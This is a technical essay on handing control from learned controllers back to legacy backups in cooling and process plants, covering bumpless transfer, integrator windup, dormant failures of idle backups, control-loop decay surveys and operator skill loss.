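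This method doesn't require advance proof that the backup is safe, so even the backup can be a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the checks are correct. In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft under neural-network control crossed a circle without colliding, but the same networks caused a collision without the checks.

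This is a good answer to the computing problem, especially for slow plants. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes leaves far more time for simulation than an aircraft does, and the Yokkaichi team already has a simulator of its column. But each sequence must end in a safe state. A car can pull over, and a cooling plant can run at full cooling if it has the capacity. A power grid has no comparable safe state, and for some chemical processes the only one may be a shutdown.

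The predictions also need an accurate model of the plant. Mehmood and colleagues reply, correctly, that the traditional method needs one too, but this means that run-time checks give no extra protection against a backup that has weakened unnoticed. In the scalar example, suppose x is 0.75 and the learned controller proposes u = 0.5. The check predicts that x will be 0.88 at the next step and that the backup can bring it back with a push of 1, so it allows the command. If the backup can actually push with only 0.8, the command takes the plant out of the recoverable region.

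## Transferring control without a jump in the plant

The backup in the last section's worked example pushed at full strength as soon as it took over. A real backup controller also has an internal memory, which keeps responding to the plant even while the backup isn't steering it. If engineers connect the backup's output directly to the equipment, the first command can be badly wrong even though the controller is working as designed.

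### What an idle controller accumulates

Most process loops use a PID controller without the derivative term, which engineers call a PI controller:

u = K × e + I, with dI/dt = (K/Tᵢ) × e

Here I is the integral term. In normal operation the plant keeps I within bounds. If I grows too large, the valve opens too far, the water gets too cold, the error changes sign and I falls.

That correction stops working when the valve no longer follows the controller. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) describes the usual case, in which an actuator reaches its limit. A car on cruise control meets a hill so steep that even full throttle restores its speed only slowly, and the integral term keeps growing for as long as the car is too slow. When the car gets back to its set speed 20 seconds later, the controller's output is still above full throttle, so the car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds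 or so to settle. This build-up of the integral term, called integrator windup, can also happen in an idle controller, because the valve is following something else.

Suppose a learned controller holds a cooling valve at 62% while the water stays one degree too warm. The legacy PI controller is idle but still calculating, with K = 4% per degree and Tᵢ = 10 minutes. Its integral term was 62 when the learned controller took over, and it rises by 4/10 = 0.4 points a minute, reaching 86 after an hour. The proportional term adds 4, so if the legacy controller takes over at that point, the valve jumps 28 points to 90%. After a week the integral term would have risen by about 4,000 points, unless the software caps it.

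The jump is also slow to disappear. If holding the setpoint takes a valve opening of about 66%, the integral has to fall from 86 to 66, and it can only fall while the water is too cold. With the water one degree below the setpoint, this takes 50 minutes.

### Tracking the active controller

Bumpless transfer is a change of controller that causes no sudden jump in the commands sent to the equipment. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) applies the term to going from manual to automatic control, switching between controllers, and changing a controller's settings while it runs.

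The standard method makes the idle controller follow the active one. Åström and Murray add a correction to the integral term:

dI/dt = (K/Tᵢ) × e + k × (u − uₐ)

Here u is the command going to the valve, uₐ is the idle controller's own output, and k sets how quickly the correction acts. If uₐ drifts above u, the correction pulls the integral down. In the example, the integral settles at about 58. Adding the proportional term of 4 gives 62, so the valve starts where the learned controller left it. The PI controller then opens the valve by 0.4 points a minute, as it should, while the water stays one degree too warm.

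Åström and Murray point out that the match is exact only when the error is zero. Otherwise the idle output is off by (K × e)/(Tᵢ × k). With k = 4 per minute, that is 0.1 points, too small for anyone to notice. Some industrial controllers skip the gradual correction. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an instruction that calculates the integral value that would produce the present output.

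All of this depends on the idle controller receiving the right signal. In MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer with a Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controller*, the designer has to connect the active controller's output to the idle controller's tracking input. In an older plant, the PI loop may have tracked only an operator's manual setting, in which case whoever installs the learned controller has to add this connection. It should carry the command that reaches the valve after any safety check, not the one the learned controller proposed.

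Plant staff don't all mean the same thing by "bumpless" either. In a question published by ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, Brian Hrankowsky reports finding two definitions in his company's plants. Under the one that 99% use, a loop returning to automatic also changes its setpoint to match the current measurement, and does nothing until one of them changes. In the valve example, the PI controller's setpoint would move to the current water temperature, which is one degree too warm, and the valve would stay at 62%. That is sensible after an operator has deliberately settled a loop by hand, but it seems a poor default for a fallback, since the learned controller's failure may have caused the wrong temperature.

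Matching the first command is also a fairly modest goal. In *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*, Paxman and Vinnicombe choose the incoming controller's initial memory to minimise the whole disturbance that follows the switch. Their method needs a model of the plant and a measurement or estimate of its current state, whereas tracking needs only the valve command.

### A smooth command to a plant in an unfamiliar state

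Even a perfectly tracked PI loop can take over a plant in a state that the legacy rules would never have produced. In a cooling plant, the learned controller chooses which machines run as well as the target water temperature, and on/off decisions have no integral term to reset.

In the Trane trials, the old sequence of operations (SOO) used a fixed setpoint for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. Luo and colleagues found that the learned controller chose lower setpoints on average. It could also decide when to use free cooling, in which cold outdoor air cools the water without running the chillers' compressors. If the SOO took over during free cooling in weather when its rules called for compressors, it would have to start chillers.

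Even the setpoints could conflict. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so the learned controller could set that chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water. If the SOO then set it to 45°F, the plant would get 43°F water and waste energy, although the new setpoint would look normal on the screen.

Limits on starting and stopping equipment make the mismatch harder to undo. Suppose the learned controller stops a chiller because very cold condenser water lets the others carry the load, and ten minutes later the SOO takes over and lets that water warm up. The SOO may need the chiller again but have to wait nearly two hours for it, if the trials' two-hour limit on chiller cycling also applies to the SOO. The SOO's timers also need the right starting values. If they paused while the SOO was idle, it might restart a machine that had just stopped.

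Stored heat and liquid also take time to change. If a chilled-water system holds 200 cubic metres and the water is 2°C warmer than the SOO's setpoint, the plant has to remove about 470 kWh of heat, which takes about 70 minutes with 400 kW of spare cooling capacity. Meanwhile, the rules may start another chiller because the water is warm, then stop it soon after the water cools. A similar problem can occur with a tank in a chemical plant. If the learned controller normally keeps the tank 85% full and an old rule starts a pump at 80%, the pump starts as soon as the rule takes over.

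The Trane engineers dropped the first two hours of data after each handover because of this kind of carry-over. They chose two hours as a margin, not as a measured recovery time. Some effects end much sooner; for example, the plant could meet a new water flow setpoint in about five minutes.

### Ramps, run times and neutral states

A ramp limits how fast a command can change. At two points a minute, the 28-point valve jump would take 14 minutes, which gives the rest of the plant time to adjust. But the valve would still move toward 90%, so a ramp doesn't replace correcting the integral term.

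Another approach blends the two controllers. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) writes the command as

u = W₁ × u_learned + W₂ × u_backup

The ordinary Simplex architecture switches the weights on the two controllers' commands from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 in one step, while the weighted version can use values in between. Blending suits a handover to a learned controller, because both controllers are presumably working properly then. In a fallback, blending would keep mixing in commands from a controller that may have just failed, so it seems safer to ramp from the last command the plant accepted. Blending also doesn't work for on/off commands, such as turning a chiller on or off.

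*A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) recommends delaying the switch until the incoming controller's signal is close to the outgoing one. This suits a planned changeover, when nothing is urgent. If the learned controller has gone wrong, the backup should take over without waiting to match its signal.

A smooth transfer can also use up the safety margin that the fallback trigger was designed to protect. In the earlier one-variable example, the backup had to take over by x = 0.81 if it could push at full strength immediately. If a ramp instead takes half a time unit to move the command from +1 to −1, the plant keeps drifting the wrong way during the first part of the ramp, so the backup has to take over by x = 0.42. Engineers who add a ramp to protect the equipment therefore need to recalculate the trigger. When the margin is too small for a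 ramp, jolting the valve may be less harmful than switching gradually.

Minimum run times smooth the transfer for on/off equipment, roughly as ramps do for valves. If the learned controller has left two chillers running and the rules call for one, a minimum run time keeps the second on until that time has passed. This wastes some energy but avoids a stop that the rules might reverse 20 minutes later. A minimum off time is riskier because it can withhold cooling that the plant needs, so perhaps the fallback should be allowed to override it when temperatures approach a limit.

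The control system can put the plant in a neutral state after leaving the learned controller and before starting the old rules in the SOO. It might keep the same machines running, block optional starts and stops, and move the setpoints gradually to conservative values. The SOO takes over once temperatures and flows are back in its usual operating range. Google's "neutral state" and smooth-transfer mechanism may work like this, but the company hasn't explained either. The plant must be able to stay safely in the neutral state for a while. Holding everything still would not work for a column whose level drifts, or for any plant that is unstable without active control.

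### Returning to the learned controller

There are good reasons to make the return to the learned controller manual, as it was in the Trane trials after a manual shut-off. The return is rarely urgent, since the legacy controller is running the plant and waiting loses only the savings the learned controller would have made. A person can use that time to find out what went wrong and choose a quiet hour for the change.

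The learned controller also needs a sensible starting point. Luo and colleagues limited how far each continuous setting could move from its previous value in one five-minute cycle. If the learned controller measures that limit from the SOO's last values, the settings change gradually when it takes back control. They describe no matching limit for handing control to the SOO.

Learned controllers can also have integral terms. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) added one to a neural network that stops plasma from drifting up or down in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In one simulated test, the integral term cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error by nearly 80%. This term would presumably need the same protection against windup whenever the network is idle.

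In each of Xing and colleagues' tests on the real machine, the learned controller took over from the usual PID controller for a set window and then handed control back. In one discharge, the network held the plasma well for 100 milliseconds, but the oscillation grew once the plasma current began to fall. The plant returned to its usual controls on schedule 100 milliseconds later, and large movements followed. Xing and colleagues left these movements out of their evaluation because the learned controller was no longer controlling the plasma. The falling current, rather than the handover, may have caused them, but the plant was already unsettled when the fallback took over.

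Frequent switching can cause instability by itself, even between two controllers that are each stable. Paxman and Vinnicombe demonstrate this with a plant that behaves like a weight on a spring with very little friction. Two controllers, with gains of 2 and 4, push it back towards the centre like a softer and a stiffer spring. Under either one alone, the oscillation shrinks by 13% to 17% with each half-swing.

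Suppose control switches to the stiffer gain whenever the weight is farthest out, and to the softer one whenever it is moving fastest. The stiff gain pulls the weight in quickly, and the soft gain then slows it less on the way out, so it travels farther than before. Solving the equations for this pattern gives a swing that grows by about 10% every half-swing, so after ten half-swings it is about two and a half times as large.

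Resetting the controllers' memory can't help in this case, because simple gains have no memory. Paxman and Vinnicombe rebuild the two controllers with internal states that keep evolving whichever controller is active. The system is then stable under any pattern of switching, but takes more than 50 seconds to settle. Resetting those states at each switch makes it settle much faster.

A switching rule can also offer some protection. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) let a program choose between a learned controller and a fallback at every step. They prove that the combination reaches its goal and stays there, provided the fallback would do so alone and certain other assumptions hold. They tested the method only in simulation, and it does not prevent the plant from breaking limits along the way. A cooling plant would also need some way to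 account for the wear from starting and stopping machines.

The simplest protection is a dwell time, a minimum period between switches. Hespanha et al. (2003) warn that the controller in charge may perform unacceptably before the next switch is allowed. A fallback mostly avoids this problem if the wait applies only to switching back to the learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), the backup can take over at any time, but the learned controller can return only after the dwell time has passed and only if its next action would keep the system in the safe region.

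An average dwell time is more flexible. It limits the number of switches in any period of length T to N₀ + T/τ, where τ is the average spacing and N₀ is a small allowance for quick changes. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 6 hours, control could change at most six times in a day, but an operator who switched by mistake could still switch back immediately.

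## How an unused backup controller goes out of date

Tracking and ramps make a handover smooth only if the backup controller still works when it takes over. A backup that sits idle for years can become unreliable for three main reasons. It can develop faults that nobody notices, the plant can change until the backup's settings no longer suit it, and the people, spare parts and software needed to maintain the backup can disappear. A single test is unlikely to catch all of these problems. Switching the backup on for an hour would reveal a dead network card, but probably not a rule written for more chiller capacity than the plant now has.

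### Faults that nobody notices

If a cooling plant's everyday controller breaks, the building gets warm and somebody complains, but nobody notices if the idle backup breaks. A dormant failure is a fault in standby equipment that stays hidden until someone tests or needs the equipment. A proof test is a planned test that reveals such faults.

Reliability engineers use a simple formula for how often standby equipment will be broken. They use it mostly for safety systems such as shutdown valves, which also spend nearly all their lives waiting. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group named after the safety standard IEC 61508, gives a short derivation. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures, and suppose a test at time zero found the backup working. The probability that it has broken by time t is

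F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation holds while λt is small. At time T the next test finds any fault, someone repairs it, and the probability drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, the probability looks like the teeth of a saw. Its average over one tooth is the average unavailability:

U = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

If the plant is equally likely to need the backup at any moment, U is the chance that the backup is broken when it is needed.

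Suppose hidden failures occur 0.1 times a year on average, or once every ten years. This rate is illustrative, since there seems to be no published figure for legacy controllers that back up learned ones, but it is not extreme. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand use an example component with two hidden failures per million hours, or about 0.0175 a year. A backup that needs six such components to work, perhaps a sensor, a processor, a power supply, a network link and two relays, would fail about 0.1 times a year.

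In the Trane trials, the old sequence of operations (SOO) took over every second day, and each takeover served as a proof test. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 failures per year, testing every two days gives an unavailability of 0.1 × (2/365) / 2, or about 0.03%. Testing the same equipment yearly gives about 5%, roughly 180 times as high. If nobody tests the backup for four years, the chance that it is broken by the end is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

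By the same reasoning, a fault that a test finds in a single backup has been there, on average, for half the test interval. A plant that finds a broken backup at its yearly test has therefore probably been running without a working one for about six months.

These results assume that the failure rate is constant, that every test finds every fault, and that a repair leaves the backup as good as new. They also assume that testing and repair take no time and that the test itself breaks nothing. The failure rate is also uncertain. The 61508 Association warns that rates for similar components commonly vary by up to a factor of three either way, depending on their surroundings. In the example, the chance of a broken backup after four years without a test could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 70%. This makes the formula more useful for showing how much the test interval matters than for predicting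 the risk at a particular plant.

For a controller, the least realistic assumption is probably that a test finds every fault. Starting the SOO on a mild spring morning checks the computer and the network, but it doesn't show whether the rules can cope with the hottest week of summer. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare allow for this with an extra term, Q₀, the probability of a defect that the test never checks. If testing and repair take little time, the unavailability becomes

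U = Q₀ + (1 − Q₀) × λT/2

If Q₀ is 5%, unavailability is nearly 10% with yearly tests. It is still just over 5% with tests every two days, because repeating a test doesn't reveal faults that the test doesn't check for.

A constant failure rate is also doubtful for software, which doesn't wear out. If a rule set that worked last year fails now, it's usually because someone changed something around it, so failures probably cluster around upgrades and maintenance shutdowns.

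### Changes in the plant

The fouling, sensor drift and software changes that Luo and colleagues saw in the Trane plants can each leave an idle backup out of date. A chiller loses efficiency over months or years as it fouls, then recovers at once when someone cleans its heat exchanger. A fixed rule tuned for a clean chiller can therefore go wrong gradually and become right again after a cleaning. If an engineer retuned the rule while the chiller was dirty, a cleaning can suddenly make it wrong, and it can gradually become right again as the chiller fouls.

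Suppose a chiller can provide 2,000 kW of cooling, and the SOO starts a second one when the load reaches 1,800 kW. If fouling has cut the first chiller's capacity by 10%, it is already at its maximum when the SOO starts the second, and the water warms up until the second is running. The lost capacity also shrinks the recoverable region, so a fallback trigger calculated for a clean plant may activate too late.

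Sensor drift shows up when only one chiller is running. The water leaving it is then the same water that enters the main supply pipe, so the sensors at the two points should nearly agree. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found lasting differences, followed by a large jump when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. (Small differences are normal because the sensors are in slightly different places.)

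Engineers changed the control software several times during the trials, but the daily alternation would have quickly exposed any change that broke the SOO. In a permanent deployment, the learned controller would run within five minutes of each change, but the SOO might not run for years. If engineers made five changes a year, and each had a 2% chance of breaking the SOO, the chance that at least one had broken it after four years would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). These figures are invented, but they show that ordinary maintenance could do as much harm as the random faults in the earlier example.

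Updating the backup automatically only partly solves the problem. Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* describes a model at Showa Denko's Oita plant that estimated the concentration of aromatic compounds in cracked gasoline. The laboratory measured the concentration about once a day, and the model updated itself with each result. After about 100 days, the pressure of a compressor changed, and the estimates were biased from then on despite the updates. A method that built a new model for each estimate from similar past data reduced the typical error by about a third.

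Kano and Ogawa also warn that a model which keeps updating while the process stays in a narrow range can adapt to that range so closely that it stops working elsewhere. This could be a serious problem for a backup that learns from current plant data, because the learned controller determines where the plant operates. As the backup adapted to the learned controller's usual operating conditions, it would become less accurate in the conditions that follow a fallback.

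### The chiller that needed a 47°F setpoint

The Trane chiller that needed a setpoint of 47°F to deliver 45°F water also illustrates a maintenance problem. A chiller controls itself using its own outlet sensor, and this chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. Nobody had programmed the mismatch into the learned controller. It had learned from the plant's data which setpoints led to which supply temperatures.

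Luo and colleagues present this as an advantage of the learned controller, and it is one, but they don't establish which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read 2°F too high, the water really was at 45°F and the correction was right. If the main sensor read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and the learned controller was breaking the limit while the plant's records showed it complying. The two readings alone can't show which sensor was wrong, so someone would have to measure the water with a third thermometer. The learned controller corrects towards whichever sensor its constraint uses, even if that sensor is faulty.

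A controller that compensates for faults can plausibly hide them from maintenance staff, leaving them unrepaired when the fallback takes over, although the trials did not test this. With the miscalibrated sensor, the SOO supplies colder water than requested and the plant uses more energy than it should. An engineer who follows up either clue may find the sensor and recalibrate it. Under the learned controller, the water is 45°F and the extra energy use disappears. The only remaining clue is a setpoint of 47°F, and the staff have probably become used to unusual setpoints.

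The sensor may then go uncorrected for years and drift further. When the SOO eventually takes over, the full error affects it at once. In the Trane example, this would only make the water too cold. If the chiller's sensor had drifted the other way and read 2°F low, the SOO's setpoint of 45°F would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit, and the plant would probably have been in some difficulty already.

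Ordinary controllers also hide faults by compensating for them, as Bainbridge pointed out, but a PID loop can adjust only one command. A learned controller that sets 12 values has more ways to compensate. For example, it could run the cooling towers harder to make up for a fouled chiller, and a person looking only at the chiller would see little wrong.

Sensor faults can still be found while a learned controller compensates for them. Luo and colleagues found the miscalibration by analysing why the learned controller's decisions differed from the SOO's. If the result is always 2°F away from the setpoint, that offset effectively measures the sensor error, and a maintenance team that listed such offsets every month might find bad sensors sooner than it did under the old rules. But the trials had a research team with a strong interest in explaining the controller's behaviour, and a building with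 two technicians may have nobody to do this work.

### Surveys of PID loops

There appear to be no surveys of legacy controllers kept as backups for learned ones. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of ordinary controllers in daily use. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reports on 26,000 PID controllers from a worldwide sample of continuous process plants, with data from the two years up to about 2000. Nash (2020), who heads the monitoring company Control Station, analysed data from 116 of its customers' plants and compared the results with a 1993 article by David Ender. Ender, the president of another control company, drew on projects at hundreds of plants.

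| Survey | Sample | Not in normal automatic control | Tuning or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ender, 1993 | Projects at hundreds of plants | Over 30% | 65% poorly tuned, or detuned to hide other problems |
| Desborough and Miller, about 2000 | 26,000 controllers | 36% | 22% fair, 10% poor |
| Nash, 2020 | 116 plants | 14% most of the time, 5% occasionally | 20% need tuning, 25% fair |

The surveys measure slightly different things. Desborough and Miller counted a controller as out of automatic control if, for more than 30% of the data, it was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit. Some of these controllers were meant to be in that state, such as one for a bypass used only at startup. But many of those in manual were obsolete or could not run in automatic because of an operating problem.

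PID control has probably improved since the 1990s, but perhaps by less than the table suggests, because plants that buy monitoring software are likely to look after their loops better than average. The sources also had commercial interests. Desborough and Miller worked for Honeywell, which was developing a monitoring product and could benefit from evidence that plants neglected their loops. Nash could benefit from showing that monitored plants do well.

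A controller can also be in automatic and still work badly. Kano and Ogawa describe a Japanese chemical plant with 190 PID loops, 90% of which stayed in automatic for 30 days. But operators had loosened the tuning so much that disturbances easily upset the process and changes in production rate took a long time. Engineers retuned 112 loops in 12 days, and the spread of the controlled variables fell by 37% on average. An owner who checks only that the fallback's loops are in automatic could miss this decay.

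The causes are often outside the controller. Desborough and Miller describe an environmental team that checked valves for leaks and tightened the packing around any leaky stem. Weeks later, an operator would complain that the loop had become sluggish and was oscillating, and a technician would loosen the packing again. If only an idle backup used the valve, no one would complain, and the packing would stay tight until the backup had to move the valve.

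The PID loops beneath a learned controller usually stay in use, but the learned controller may hide their decline. If a temperature loop has become slow, the controller could learn to reach the right temperature sooner by setting the target past it. If the SOO then took over, it would set the target to the right temperature, and the loop would respond more slowly than it used to under the SOO. This is again an inference, but the surveys suggest that there are many slow loops.

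### How long advanced process control lasts

Advanced process control (APC) resembles a learned controller's backup more closely than a single PID loop does, and in some plants it is the backup. Imubit's controllers, for example, can return control of a unit to the APC beneath them. APC has a reputation for decaying quickly, but the best-known figures are poorly supported.

Desborough and Miller state that as many as 30% of model predictive controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar share ineffective by setting the limits too tightly. They report no sample for these figures, although they do for their PID results. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, published in 2006, says that such controllers commonly lose half their original value within three years. It says that 25% fail within months, 40% fail within about three years if they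 have inadequate support and no monitoring, 25% continue with reduced benefits, and 10% improve. The article doesn't explain where these shares come from, and it introduces a case study of a monitoring product.

Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that about 65% of APC projects without regular maintenance are turned off in their second and third years. It cites the 2006 article, a private communication and a 2008 consultancy report. Since 25% and 40% add up to 65%, the newer figure may well be the older one with slightly different timing, and citing both as separate evidence probably counts one estimate twice.

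The 2006 article also mentions two more favorable surveys of running time. Shell's APC was running 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking company Solomon found 77%. Both results are hard to reconcile with a 65% failure rate, unless the surveys left out abandoned controllers or the owners kept reviving them. Revival seems to be common, since Oil & Gas Journal reports that companies often start a project within five years that closely resembles the original.

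The causes of decline are better supported than the rates, because engineers at different companies describe similar causes. BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, one of Desborough and Miller's cases, installed model predictive control in 1994 on a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The refinery upgraded the software in 1998 but, as was common, did not retest the plant to update the models. That year the feed and the product mix changed, and a temperature oscillation spread from one reactor through much of the unit. The program that maximised the feed could no longer run safely. Engineers restored it by updating a small fraction of the models, retuning PID loops and changing some temperature limits. A backup controller that gets its security updates on time could easily end up with outdated models of the plant in the same way.

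In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, describes another refinery where the optimiser on a catalytic cracker had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually narrowed the limits on nearly all the controllers beneath it, until the optimiser had no freedom to optimise anything. Boder calls this the most common problem with such controllers. *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, by Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, lists causes of lost performance from their experience at the Brazilian company Braskem, which had advanced process control (APC) on 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. The causes include poor models and tuning, server and network failures, process changes, new product recipes and staff turnover, but the paper doesn't report how often each occurs.

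These controllers were all in use, or were supposed to be, and idle backups may decay more slowly or more quickly. The APC figures may overstate how fast a simple rule set decays, because nobody narrows the limits of a controller that isn't running and an SOO has no detailed model to go out of date. But operators at Grangemouth could see the oscillation, and the refinery was losing money until somebody fixed it. An idle backup causes no oscillations or losses, so its problems can build up for much longer. The APC figures can't be converted into a failure rate for legacy controllers, but they show that a control system can decay within a few years even when its owner would profit from maintaining it.

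### Losing the people, parts and software

Even a backup in perfect order can be nearly useless if nobody can repair or adjust it. According to Desborough and Miller, process plants around 2000 had about three million basic controllers and perhaps 10,000 control engineers, or about 300 controllers per engineer. Many plants had no dedicated control engineer. The engineers valued work on model predictive control, but other people did not consider PID tuning a particularly valuable skill. A learned controller seems likely to strengthen that preference, since few ambitious engineers would choose to look after the system it replaced.

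Often only a few people understand a controller, and what they know isn't written down. Oil & Gas Journal notes that the engineers who commission a controller usually move on to other projects, with little or no overlap with the people who will support it, and that their documentation is often inadequate. Kano and Ogawa report a 2009 Japanese survey covering 305 applications of model predictive control, in which 44% of the answers on maintenance named passing on engineering know-how as the main problem and 33% named responding to lost performance. Only about 20 respondents answered the survey's questions on control methods, but its results fit the warning Skogestad cites that expertise in advanced regulatory control is disappearing.

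Hardware and software age too. Desborough and Miller reported that the median age of distributed control systems in US refineries and power plants was seven years and rising, and that many plants had 15-year-old systems. In the Japanese survey, 94% of the model predictive controllers came from vendors, so most owners depended on another company for updates. An expiring support contract is an urgent problem while such a controller runs the plant, but the owner may be tempted to let the contract lapse once the controller has become the backup.

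Replacement parts can also cause dormant failures. Technicians generally replace failed instruments with newer digital ones, which may have a different range or unit. Luo and colleagues found some sensors whose units did not match the constants in the learned controller's constraints, and corrected the mismatches because they were preparing to use the data. If a technician later replaces a sensor and updates only the learned controller's settings, the SOO could take over and compare a temperature in Celsius with a limit in Fahrenheit.

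The reliability formula can include the loss of support as a longer repair time. If repairs take an average time R, and the plant keeps running on the learned controller in the meantime, they add about λR to the backup's unavailability. At 0.1 failures a year, a repair that takes a day adds almost nothing. If the owner has to spend three months finding a retired engineer or a second-hand circuit board, it adds 2.5 percentage points, half the unavailability that remains with yearly testing. The owner knows the backup is down during a repair, and can put an extra operator on shift or restrict the learned controller until the backup works again.

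Lack of funding is probably the underlying problem. According to Oil & Gas Journal, control applications with clearly documented benefits are the ones likely to get maintenance funding. A backup prevents a loss perhaps once in several years, and that benefit won't appear in a monthly report on energy savings. The learned controller's savings will, so it is likely to get the maintenance budget.

### Failures that both controllers share

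The formula λT/2 gives the chance that the backup is broken at a random moment. The chance may be higher when the learned controller has failed and the backup is needed, because whatever stopped the learned controller may have stopped the backup too.

In the Trane plants, both controllers acted through the same building management system, so a failure there could have disabled both. They presumably shared many sensors too. Luo and colleagues found missing data and sensor readings that were stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or were physically impossible. The learned controller's software detected many of these problems automatically and filled short gaps with recent readings. An older SOO may lack such checks, which would make it less tolerant of bad data than the learned controller.

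Suppose the sensor on the main supply pipe sticks at 44°F on a hot afternoon. The reading is below the learned controller's 45°F limit, so the controller starts no extra chiller. No limit trigger fires, because it reads the same sensor. Eventually people complain, and an operator switches to the SOO, which also reads 44°F and doesn't start another chiller either. The backup is working as its engineers intended and would have passed a proof test the day before.

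An invented example shows how much such failures matter. If a plant needs its fallback twice a year and the backup is unavailable 5% of the time, both controllers fail together about once in ten years. If one in ten of the events that stop the learned controller also stops the backup, both fail together about 0.29 times a year (0.2 + 1.8 × 0.05), or once every three and a half years. Testing the backup every two days would almost eliminate the independent failures, but both controllers would still fail together once every five years.

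Adding a second backup helps less than it seems to. If two backups are each unavailable 5% of the time and engineers test both on the same day, both are unavailable about 0.33% of the time, not the 0.25% that multiplying gives. The 61508 Association shows that the correct formula in this case is λ²T²/3, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The result is higher because each backup is most likely to be down just before the next test, so their downtime tends to overlap. Failures with a shared cause add much more to the unavailability. The usual method assumes that a fraction β of failures hits every unit at once. With β at 10%, the figure rises to about 0.77%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from shared failures. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three identical units, two of which must work, shared failures account for about 87% of the unavailability at the same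 β.

Lundteigen and Rausand recommend modelling a power supply that the whole system depends on as an extra component in series with the rest, so its unavailability adds to the total however many backups there are. If the learned controller and the SOO run in the same cabinet, one failed power supply can stop both.

A learned controller that runs in the cloud has an advantage here because it uses different computers from the SOO, and the SOO doesn't need the network link that is most likely to fail. But the two controllers still share the building management system and the sensors. A second supply-temperature sensor, connected only to the SOO, would help in the hot-afternoon example if somebody compared the two sensors' readings often enough to notice when they differ.

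## How operators lose manual skill

Operators can also become unreliable as a fallback when they go years without practice, as those at Yokkaichi may have done. Skill decay is the loss of trained ability through lack of practice. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, but mostly in students, soldiers, pilots and medical staff, so most of the evidence below comes from other jobs.

Taking over a plant requires at least four abilities. Suppose the liquid level in a distillation column is rising under a learned controller. The operator needs the judgement to decide that the controller is failing and step in, and the diagnostic skill to work out why the level is rising. They need knowledge of the plant, such as which valve affects the level and how long the effect takes. They also need the manual skill to move the valve by the right amount and correct the result without overshooting.

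These abilities probably fade at different rates. Operators build hand skill through thousands of similar repetitions with prompt feedback, until the movements need little conscious recall. Diagnosis requires recalling facts and steps in an order that changes from case to case, often with nothing on the screen to prompt the next step. Knowledge of the plant can go out of date even if an operator forgets nothing, because engineers keep changing the plant. Judgement about whether to intervene depends on attention and trust as well as memory, so it could change within weeks.

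People may also retain more of a skill than their performance after a long break suggests. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, describe a theory in which learned skills stay in long-term memory but people lose access to them as newer knowledge competes for recall. The theory fits some of the oldest experiments in the field, which Tatel (2023) reviews in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. One researcher learned to type through five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly he could relearn it after 25 years without typing, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people performed worse after a long break but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

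### How fast trained skills fade

The best-known estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel, it found almost no loss of skill within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss takes an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of people who have just finished training. Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones.

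The well-known long-term figure rests on little data. Half the data points covered a week or less, and only 2%, about four, covered more than a year. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, included only research relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss of 0.38. Losses after more than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the break.

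Tatel's own analysis drew on 457 sources, many of them recent medical studies with longer breaks from practice. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that the loss grows by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed. In the dissertation, Tatel estimated that people lose the whole gain after between one year and two and a half years.

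Taken literally, these figures would mean that by mid-2024 the Yokkaichi operators had lost everything they had learned about running the column by hand. That is almost certainly too pessimistic for the veterans. Tatel notes that most people finish training before a skill becomes automatic, but an operator who had adjusted the same valves every 15 minutes for years was far past that point. The estimate may be more accurate for someone who learned the job a few months before the AI took over.

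Studies provide little evidence about how well extra practice protects a skill. An earlier meta-analysis found a moderate benefit from practising beyond the point of proficiency. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they analysed didn't report enough to tell how much extra practice people had done.

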